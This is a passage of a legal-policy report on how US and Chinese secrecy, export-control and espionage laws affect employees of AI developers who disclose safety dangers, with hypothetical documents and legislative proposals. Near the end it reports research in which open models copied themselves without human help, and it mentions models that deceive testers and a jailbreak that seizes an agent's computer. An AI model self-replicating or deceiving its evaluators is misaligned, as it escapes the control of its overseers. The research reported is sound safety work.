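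The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, can order an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, but the agency can appeal to the president. Officials who deliberately or negligently break the rule can lose their pay, their jobs or their authority to classify. People with authorized access can challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. But the order gives nobody a right to sue, and an engineer without a clearance cannot use the challenge process.

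Punishment for improper classification appears to be rare. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former head of the oversight office, filed a complaint about a document that prosecutors had used against Thomas Drake, a whistleblower at the National Security Agency. Leonard thought officials had classified it without good reason. The office rejected his complaint the following year.

The executive order does not override the Atomic Energy Act, so its ban does not govern Restricted Data. The Energy Department's own regulations contain a similar ban, but the department hears challenges to its own decisions. That ban also restrains only officials who decide to classify something, whereas Restricted Data is secret under the Act without anyone's decision. If a transcript proves that managers ignored a danger and also reveals how a weapon works, their misconduct does not make the design public. The department's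 inspector general and congressional committees can still use the secret evidence to investigate the misconduct.

Since 2009 the Justice Department has had a similar policy for the state secrets privilege. It says it will not defend a claim that an agency makes to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. This policy might have helped the widows, but the department can change it at any time. Fisher wanted Congress to specify in a 2008 bill that the privilege "may not shield illegal or unconstitutional activities", but the bill did not pass.

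### Private AI developers

In most of these historical cases, the government was responsible for the hazard, held the evidence and decided what was secret. A private AI developer cannot classify its own mistakes. Document A in the engineer's file, a memo showing that the company skipped a safety test, is an ordinary company record. Neither the state secrets privilege nor the Atomic Energy Act prevents the engineer from showing it to a journalist. To stop the disclosure, the company would have to rely on its confidentiality agreement and trade-secret law.

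The comparison is closer when a developer works for the government. Private companies operated Rocky Flats under federal contracts that shielded them from much outside regulation and from the cost of the settlement. If an AI company builds models for classified military work or receives classified test results, officials could share its interest in keeping a failure quiet. Even without a request from the company, officials might classify a report for good reasons and also hide the company's negligence by doing so.

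These cases do not show how often government secrecy hides negligence. They are well known because the concealment eventually failed, and nobody can count the cases in which it succeeded, or those in which secrecy protected only real secrets. Concealment also did not always depend on secrecy law, since officials at Rocky Flats hid contamination for years largely by denying it.

The two cases suggest that outside access to evidence matters. Martell could test the soil himself, but the widows could not inspect the wreckage or the maintenance records. Researchers can similarly test an AI model that a company has released, but not one that it uses only internally. In that case, an employee may be the only person able to warn them.

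## Proposals to make some AI information secret by law

No US statute makes information secret simply because it explains how to build or improve an AI model. Since 2024, politicians and researchers have proposed restrictions on model weights, research and test results that would come closer to this. The nearest precedent is the dispute over cryptography in the late 1970s, when, as with AI now, universities and companies were doing research that had valuable civilian uses but that some officials wanted to control.

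### The dispute over cryptography

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He warned that academics who discussed their cryptography research could face prosecution under the export laws. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the institute still held its symposium, and the government took no action. But some graduate students had their faculty advisers present their papers, to be sure of legal backing from their universities.

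Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency was suppressing scholarship, but in October 1978 he told the journal *Science* that he would like authority similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act, which can make private work secret from the moment it exists. He explained in a speech the next January that academics might rediscover and publish the NSA's methods of breaking foreign codes, and foreign governments would then improve their codes. Academics might also find weaknesses in the codes that the United States used.

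Inman wanted a narrower law than the Atomic Energy Act. It would cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information", and the government would have to justify each restriction in court and compensate anyone who lost money. These safeguards were serious, but none addressed the case of a researcher who wanted to warn the public that a widely used code was weak.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued that the United States, as the most computerized country in the world, had the most to lose if civilian codes stayed weak. In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, and warned that they might acquire that status through regulations or agreements if Congress did nothing.

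The NSA could also influence research through funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist who had helped invent RSA encryption, that it would not fund parts of his next project. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money because he feared the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected.

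### The voluntary review scheme

Inman had called for a dialogue with academics, and a study group of university and professional representatives began meeting in March 1980. Because the evidence was secret, the NSA's lawyer asked the group to assume that publishing cryptography could endanger national security. In May the group voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraints on publication. One observer, the mathematician Cipher Deavours, complained that few of the members knew anything about cryptography.

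Under the plan the group discussed that October, authors would choose whether to send sensitive papers to the NSA before publication. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop the paper. The director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would appoint three from outside the government.

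The group recommended a voluntary trial in 1981, over the dissent of the computer scientist George Davida. Some authors sent in papers, but the NSA had no power over anyone who refused, and the arrangement faded as public research grew. Congress never gave the agency the statute Inman had wanted.

A voluntary scheme suits researchers who are free to publish and willing to wait. It would do less for an AI company's employees, who usually have no right to publish the company's findings. If the company took part, both it and the government might review an employee's warning before anyone outside could read it.

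### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the government keep some private inventions secret. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention without permission can face up to two years in prison.

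Davida had received such an order in April 1978, for an encryption device. The material turned out to be already in print, and Inman blamed middle managers for the mistake. He set up a review by senior staff, but it did not always favor the inventor. When the reviewers disagreed about a device for scrambling radio conversations, Inman asked for a secrecy order himself, saying that in cases of doubt "we should err on the side of national security". The current executive order on classification instead tells officials not to classify information in cases of doubt.

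Inventors have had little success challenging these decisions. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that one military board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945. FA Magazine's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* later explained that claims fail partly because a secret invention has no market, so its owner cannot prove what it would have earned.

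The Act could apply to a new method of training AI models, but only if someone applied for a patent. Developers can avoid this by keeping their best methods as trade secrets. An order under the Act would bind an engineer who knew about it, even if the method was dangerous. The patent applicant, usually the company, can ask for permission to disclose the invention to particular people, but may not want to.

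### Proposals to restrict AI methods and weights

In March 2024, the consulting firm Gladstone AI published an action plan it had written for the State Department. According to *Time*, the firm said the government should urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for violations. It also proposed a new federal agency to limit the computing power developers could use for training. A ban on publishing weights would stop the engineer from posting a complete Document D online, but it would not by itself stop anyone from describing a danger.

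Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned about training methods. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that leading developers protected their "algorithmic secrets" so poorly that China could steal them. He expected the government to take a much larger role and the most sensitive work to move into secure facilities. He did not draft a statute or propose a penalty.

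OpenAI had fired him that April, and his dismissal illustrates a difficulty with his proposal. By his account, the company's main example of a leak was a document about safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material, but the company objected to a line about its planning for advanced AI. OpenAI has disputed other parts of his story. An employee and a company can disagree about whether a safety document contains a secret, and a criminal law would make that disagreement much more dangerous for the employee.

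The most sweeping idea is to classify the mathematics behind AI. The investor Marc Andreessen said in a December 2024 interview that Biden administration officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same with AI. This is one participant's recollection of private meetings, and it fits poorly with the AI Diffusion Rule that the administration issued a month later, which controlled model weights but not training methods. The historical comparison is also exaggerated, because the Atomic Energy Commission released much nuclear science while keeping weapon designs secret.

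### Proposals to ban research or dangerous systems

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how American law could restrict dangerous AI research. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, but call such classification a "classic prior restraint". They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a law limited to weights would be easier to defend. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). So even people who favor strong limits on AI expect a secrecy law for research to face a serious constitutional challenge.

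In November 2025, Scher and several colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and prohibited research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Each country would enforce the prohibition through its own laws. This goes further than secrecy because it would forbid the research itself. Governments can monitor large data centers, but they would rely heavily on employees to report forbidden research, because a few researchers testing an idea are hard to detect. Those employees would need permission to describe the research to inspectors.

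Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026). One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the ability to deceive humans. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the detailed rules and approve models before release. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

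That summary mentions no category of secret information and no exception for whistleblowers. The bill could still help the engineer, because it would make some dangerous capabilities illegal. Document C, the transcripts with biological and cyber-attack detail, would then be evidence of a possible crime by the company as well as a danger, so more whistleblower laws would cover a report of it.

However, the ban on possession could catch a whistleblower who copied a whole working model as proof. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations, so good intentions might not protect the whistleblower. The partial weights in Document D probably don't count as a "system", but copying the rest would be risky for the engineer. Developers would also have to submit their plans to the new department before building an advanced model. Those plans might contain valuable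 training methods, so the department would need rules on who could see them.

### Classified test results

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models, partly through classified tests. According to the bill text on Congress.wiki, the department would give developers a formal report on the risks it found. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the fine for deploying a model without complying as at least $1 million a day.

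The fine would apply only to companies that avoid testing, but existing secrecy law could punish an employee who disclosed a classified result. An employee who learned of a danger from the company's own tests would face less legal risk in disclosing it than one who learned of it only from the government's report, because private test results do not become classified merely because officials reach the same conclusion. Employees of a developer that relied entirely on government testing could therefore lawfully disclose less.

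### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act defines secret information broadly, but it covers a fairly narrow subject. Only a few materials can sustain a nuclear explosion, and few people outside weapons and reactor work need to know how to produce them. AI methods have no such boundary, since a technique that makes training more efficient may work equally well for a model that designs pathogens and one that translates recipes. Davida raised a similar problem in his 1980 testimony, saying that there is often little difference between theory and application in computer science, and that programmers could turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight.

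The government built the first atomic bombs in secret, so in 1946 Congress was mostly deciding whether to keep existing secrets. By contrast, private companies have developed today's leading AI models, and academics have published much of the science behind them. An AI secrecy law would have to exempt information that was already public, or it would create legal problems for ordinary textbooks. It would also apply to thousands of people who never agreed to work under government secrecy.

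Secrecy about nuclear weapons works better because someone who learns a bomb's design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, since a developer needs large numbers of them to train a leading model. Someone who steals a trained model's weights does not need those chips for training, which is a good reason to guard the weights. The case for making research papers secret is weaker, because most readers could not afford enough chips to use a paper's methods at full scale. The exception is a method that greatly reduces the number of chips needed, because it would make this barrier less effective.

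The value of making information secret also depends on how long it would stay secret. Between 1970 and 1974, British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They kept the work secret, but American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. Inman told Congress that the government had already examined every idea that public researchers had produced so far. He meant this as a reason for caution, but it also shows that outsiders were discovering the government's secrets independently. Rival AI developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so many of their methods would probably stay secret for only a short time.

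A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Computer security researchers, for example, often withhold the details of a flaw until the software's maker can fix it. But this is an argument for keeping particular findings secret until a set date, and the Atomic Energy Act sets no date for secrecy to end.

### The lattice cryptography results

In November 2026, Anthropic showed how a company can manage a sensitive finding without a secrecy statute. One of its internal Claude models had found new results about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published the results in four papers on November 30, after expert review. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

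The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break the two US standards that rely on lattices, though the group expects the attack to improve. It advised organizations to continue switching to the new codes. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 it remained confident in its standards. Readers therefore learned of the discovery along with expert assessments of how serious it was.

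The attack paper is close to the kind of work that Inman wanted the power to stop. If the government had suppressed it, other cryptographers could not have looked for improvements to the attack or checked which systems were safe. But this was a fairly easy case, because the standards survived. Britain's cybersecurity agency said separate, unpublished discoveries affected codes now in use. US officials were able to tell people what to do without publishing the method. They responded that week by urging a faster switch to newer codes, while saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

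In both cases, the people who had the finding decided what to release. An employee who thought their company was hiding a more serious flaw would have had no right to a review by a comparable panel.

### What an exception for safety reports would need

Most elements of such an exception already exist in law, but no single statute combines them. The most useful model is the immunity in trade-secret law for confidential reports to officials. An AI secrecy law could use similar wording but extend it to reports of dangers that involve no legal violation. The immunity would also have to expressly cover the secrecy law's own penalties and, for approved recipients, the export rules. Otherwise, an engineer could make a report that was lawful under one statute but violated another because the official receiving it was a foreign national.

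The law would need to name the recipients. An inspector general and the relevant congressional committees, with cleared staff and a secure way to receive documents, are obvious choices. The engineer should not have to get the company's permission first or prove that the danger is real. A reasonable belief should be enough, and the same standard should protect someone who makes an honest mistake about whether a page is secret or a recipient has clearance. The AI whistleblower bill in the U.S. Senate would add remedies against the employer but not this immunity.

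Public warnings are harder to accommodate, since a secrecy law would have little effect if anyone could publish a secret by calling it a safety report. Congress could instead specify that the law does not cover whether a test took place, whether the model passed, what kind of harm it could cause, or whether the company acted on the result. The law would then cover almost nothing in Documents A and B, while the recipe in Document D and the most dangerous pages of Document C could go only to approved recipients.

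Someone also has to settle disputes quickly. Inman's proposal that the government bear the burden of proof in court would be a good start, and Congress could add a deadline after which an unclassified summary can be published unless a judge has blocked it. Agencies now have 30 days to rule on a contractor's information, which may be too long for a warning about a model due for release the following week.

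## China's export control and state secrets laws

Chinese officials can already classify AI research as a state secret, and in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the country's most capable models. An employee of a Chinese AI developer who wants to warn people abroad has at least five laws to consider. Several of these laws can cover the same document, and different authorities apply them.

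| Law | What it covers | Who decides | What an individual risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Trade Law and its technology catalogue | Listed technologies that leave China through trade, investment or technical cooperation | The Ministry of Commerce, with other ministries | Fines, prosecution, a ban on leaving China |
| Export Control Law (2020) | Dual-use, military and nuclear items and their technical data | The Ministry of Commerce for dual-use items, defense authorities for arms | Fines, prosecution, a ban on leaving China |
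| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Secrets in several fields, including science and technology | Government bodies with classification powers | Prison, up to life for sending secrets abroad, and in the gravest cases death |
| Data Security Law (2021) | "Important" and "core" data | Sector regulators and regional governments, under a national coordinating body | Fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for sending important data abroad; prosecution in serious core-data cases |
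| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Secrets, intelligence and other material on national security and interests | State security authorities | Up to 15 days' detention and a fine, or prosecution if the act is a crime |

### Two systems of export control

*AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for AI companies expanding abroad, describes two parallel export control systems that only partly overlap. One is the technology catalogue. According to CSET, the Georgetown research center that translated it, the catalogue bans the export of a short list of technologies and requires a license for a much longer list of restricted ones. The restricted list already includes some AI technology, such as personalized recommendation algorithms, which Chinese ministries added in 2020 during the dispute over the sale of TikTok.

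The catalogue depends on a fairly narrow definition of export. The State Council's 2001 regulations on technology imports and exports (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*) define it as moving technology out of China "through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation". An unpaid warning does not obviously fit any of these, which may be the employee's best defense under the catalogue. The defense is weaker for an employee who helps a foreign institute test a model, because that looks like technical cooperation.

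Controlled items under China's Export Control Law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020) include related technical data. The controls apply to transfers out of China and also when Chinese citizens or organizations provide controlled items to foreign ones, so a Chinese engineer who shows controlled data to a foreign colleague in Beijing may be exporting it. The US deemed-export rule has a similar effect but exempts permanent residents, whereas the Chinese definition has no such exemption.

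### Secrets, data and espionage

Unlike the US executive order on classification, the State Secrets Law does not require the government to own or control information before classifying it. A government body could classify a private laboratory's discovery if disclosing it might harm national security or interests. Someone still has to make that decision, so Chinese law has no direct equivalent of the born-secret doctrine.

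However, an unmarked document may still be secret. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, sending unmarked material abroad is the same crime as sending a marked secret if the sender knows or should know that it concerns national security or interests. The crime also covers "intelligence", which the court defined as material on those subjects that is not public or should not be. Secrecy officials can assess the material after an arrest. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. According to press reports, officials classified the database only after the sale.

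The 2024 revision of the state secrets law added "work secrets". These are matters that government bodies and other units produce or obtain in their work, and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. The law left the details to separate rules. The category fits an official's draft report on a model's failure better than a private company's own test results, although a company working for the government could hold such a report. The revised law does not create a separate crime of leaking work secrets, but a prosecutor could argue that a work secret sent abroad is intelligence.

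The Data Security Law gives companies somewhat more notice of what it covers. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a lower category that each sector defines for itself. Trivium China (2026) reports, for example, that the energy regulator published a guide for its industry on June 30. Under a 2024 rule, companies applying to send data abroad need to treat it as important only if regulators have notified them that it is or have published a description that covers it.

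Article 36 of the same law could be a bigger obstacle, because it applies to data of any kind. It forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The EU AI Office may count as a law enforcement body because it enforces the AI Act. The UK's AI Security Institute probably does not, because it has no enforcement powers.

The Counter-Espionage Law can also apply to unclassified information. Since 2023 its definition of espionage has included working with foreigners to supply "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests. Under this wording, an employee who answers a foreign institute's request for test results is more exposed than one who publishes a warning unprompted.

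### Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. According to MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 of them concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the prohibited group includes models that provide services after training on China's core data. It also includes high-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. The ministries would also prohibit exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, but would restrict exports of AI that helps find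 software vulnerabilities.

For large models, the draft covers weights, source code, architecture and training know-how if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first number matches the threshold in the abandoned US control on model weights, but the US entry did not cover architecture or training methods. Under the ranking test, a model could drop out of the top ten, and perhaps out of the controls, because competitors released better ones, even if it was as dangerous as before.

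Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state-media report, quotes an industry researcher who says the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. The three tests appear to define the "important" models.

The announcement excludes AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. But a developer that releases a listed model's weights for the first time would still be exporting technology. In ifeng's transcript of the ministry's answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson said that such releases would qualify for automatic licensing and could go ahead almost as soon as the exporter applied. In the US, the EAR do not require a license to publish most technology.

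The spokesperson said that using a restricted model from abroad would not count as exporting large-model technology, whether through an API, an app, a website or an online software service, or as a lightweight version on the user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license. The US government took nearly the opposite position in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. The spokesperson's answer was about restricted models, so it does not clearly protect access to prohibited ones.

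The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. It wants to keep attack tools away from terrorists and other hostile groups and keep AI under human control. It also promised easier exports for joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A laboratory could use these arrangements for a planned exchange on safety. The ministry did not mention a fast track for urgent warnings, and an employee acting without the employer's support could hardly present a leak as joint research.

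One part of the announcement has applied since October 16. It requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take over as its owner or controller. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form covers the sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The ministry can extend the duty to other cases by notice, much as the US Commerce Department can with an is-informed letter. An employee who gives a warning is not selling or licensing anything, so the duty probably does not apply unless the ministry extends it.

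The public could comment until November 15. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the proposed prohibitions and license requirements are not yet in force.

### A warning from a Chinese laboratory

Suppose that the draft catalogue has become final and that an employee of a Chinese developer has the Chinese equivalents of the engineer's first four documents. The employee is considering a foreign researcher, a foreign AI institute and the public as possible recipients.

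Document A, the memo about a skipped safety test, contains no technology, so neither export control system should apply. The same is probably true of the scores and plain summary in Document B. Both documents could still create a risk under the secrecy and espionage laws, especially if the model serves a government agency, because a finding that an official system is easy to attack concerns national security.

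Parts of Document C, the hazardous transcripts, could contain technology that nobody may export. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of methods for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures. The announcement's stated exclusion for public information covers only AI technology, so an employee could not assume that a published biological method was exempt. The treatment of a transcript about cyberattacks would depend on whether officials regarded the output as the listed technology or only as a product of it, because the ministry says that products made with listed technologies are generally outside the controls.

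Document D, which contains the training recipe, architecture and partial weights, would clearly be listed if the model met one of the three tests. Under US law, the same file could probably be exported to most countries without a license.

The employee could give a foreign researcher the least technical version of the warning and suggest checking it through the model's public API, where the researcher could see the behavior without receiving the weights or training methods. Describing the internals over the phone would not avoid the export rules. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, advise technology companies to consider whether oral communications and remote access could count as cross-border transfers.

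Since September 2021, Chinese rules on vulnerabilities in network products have prohibited sharing undisclosed software flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. A jailbreak that only produces bad text may not count as such a flaw, but one that lets an attacker take over an AI agent's computer probably does. The US exclusion for vulnerability reports is broader, since it also covers reports to people who coordinate a fix.

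The Chinese government wants to hear about such flaws early. In November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, to the American foundation that maintained it. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The suspension was not a penalty for telling the foundation, which the rules allowed.

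Publishing the warning would help other people more than it would help the employee. Under the draft, once a model's weights or a paper are public, researchers can share that AI technology without a license. The announcement does not specify that the owner must have approved the release, so the exclusion might also cover leaked material. But the employee would be publishing the material while it was still controlled, without the automatic license that a company can get.

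Publication is no defense to a secrecy charge either. The 2001 court interpretation treats posting a state secret online as a leak, which can bring up to seven years in prison in especially serious cases. In August 2002, police detained the AIDS activist Wan Yanhai on suspicion of leaking state secrets after he circulated an internal government report on the spread of HIV in Henan province. They released him after about a month. His case shows that officials were willing to apply secrecy law to a public health warning, although it is more than twenty years old and never went to trial.

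### Travel limits on AI staff

The best-documented restriction on AI staff is a regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Sinocism's translation of Order No. 841, lets the Commerce Ministry and other authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export control or technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article limits exit bans on two other grounds to three years but states no limit for this one.

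Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. They can withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an employee might learn of the ban only at the airport. Song and Guan emphasize that officials may not ban someone merely because of their job or employer, but they name AI researchers among the people who should take particular care and keep records before they travel.

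Officials reportedly used exit bans in the AI industry before the regulation existed. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control body, cites reports that in March 2026 the authorities barred the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country during a review of Meta's purchase of the company. The case did not involve a safety warning, but CISTEC says the new regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis.

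Evidence of wider limits is weaker. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and whom they had met afterwards. *The Information* reported that March that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they are specific and come from outlets with experienced reporters in the field.

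Pattaya Mail's *Beijing's AI exit bans reveal expanding structural controls and legal enforcement measures* is a secondhand account of reports from May 2026 that the government had extended exit bans to leading researchers and founders at private companies. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a blog post on the same restrictions, wrongly treats the lack of comment from Alibaba and DeepSeek as evidence. Neither source establishes how many people the restrictions affect. Even if bans are rare, they could discourage employees who hope to work or study abroad from making safety disclosures.

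### Reporting a risk inside China

An employee can report a problem to the Chinese government without exporting anything, but there appears to be no official channel specifically for AI developers' staff. The 2023 rules on generative AI services let users complain to regulators about services that break the law. The Data Security Law lets anyone report a violation and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. In 2019 the State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks, but employees cannot enforce that policy instruction in court.

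These channels work best for illegal content, data breaches and other recognized violations. A report that a model deceives its testers might not fit any of these categories. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that a new article in the Cybersecurity Law calls for better risk prevention in AI but does not set detailed duties for companies, and that the legislature has not published an official draft of a general AI law. An employee may therefore have trouble naming a rule that the company broke. Chinese regulators have wide discretion, so they might still act on the report, but the employee could not count on learning the outcome or being free to tell anyone else about it.

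### Open models and published safety research

These laws have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing some of the world's largest open models. Trivium China reports that on June 30, 2026, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Anyone abroad can examine an open model for dangerous behavior, so the public depends less on an insider's warning. Outsiders still cannot see what the company knew before releasing a model, or test one it has not released.

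Chinese researchers also publish alarming results. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models could copy themselves onto a computer without human help. Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama model in 50%. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks that included cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. The laboratory concluded that some models had crossed its lower thresholds but none had crossed the most serious ones, which it calls red lines.

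Such papers show that Chinese law and practice leave considerable room for public discussion of AI dangers, including dangers in Chinese models. But the researchers chose to publish their own work, and the Fudan team tested models that anyone could download. An employee who reveals a private model's test results against the company's wishes has no comparable precedent. The draft catalogue would widen the gap between authorized and unauthorized disclosure, because a company could get an automatic license to release its model, while an employee who sent part of the same model to a foreign safety institute could face an exit ban.
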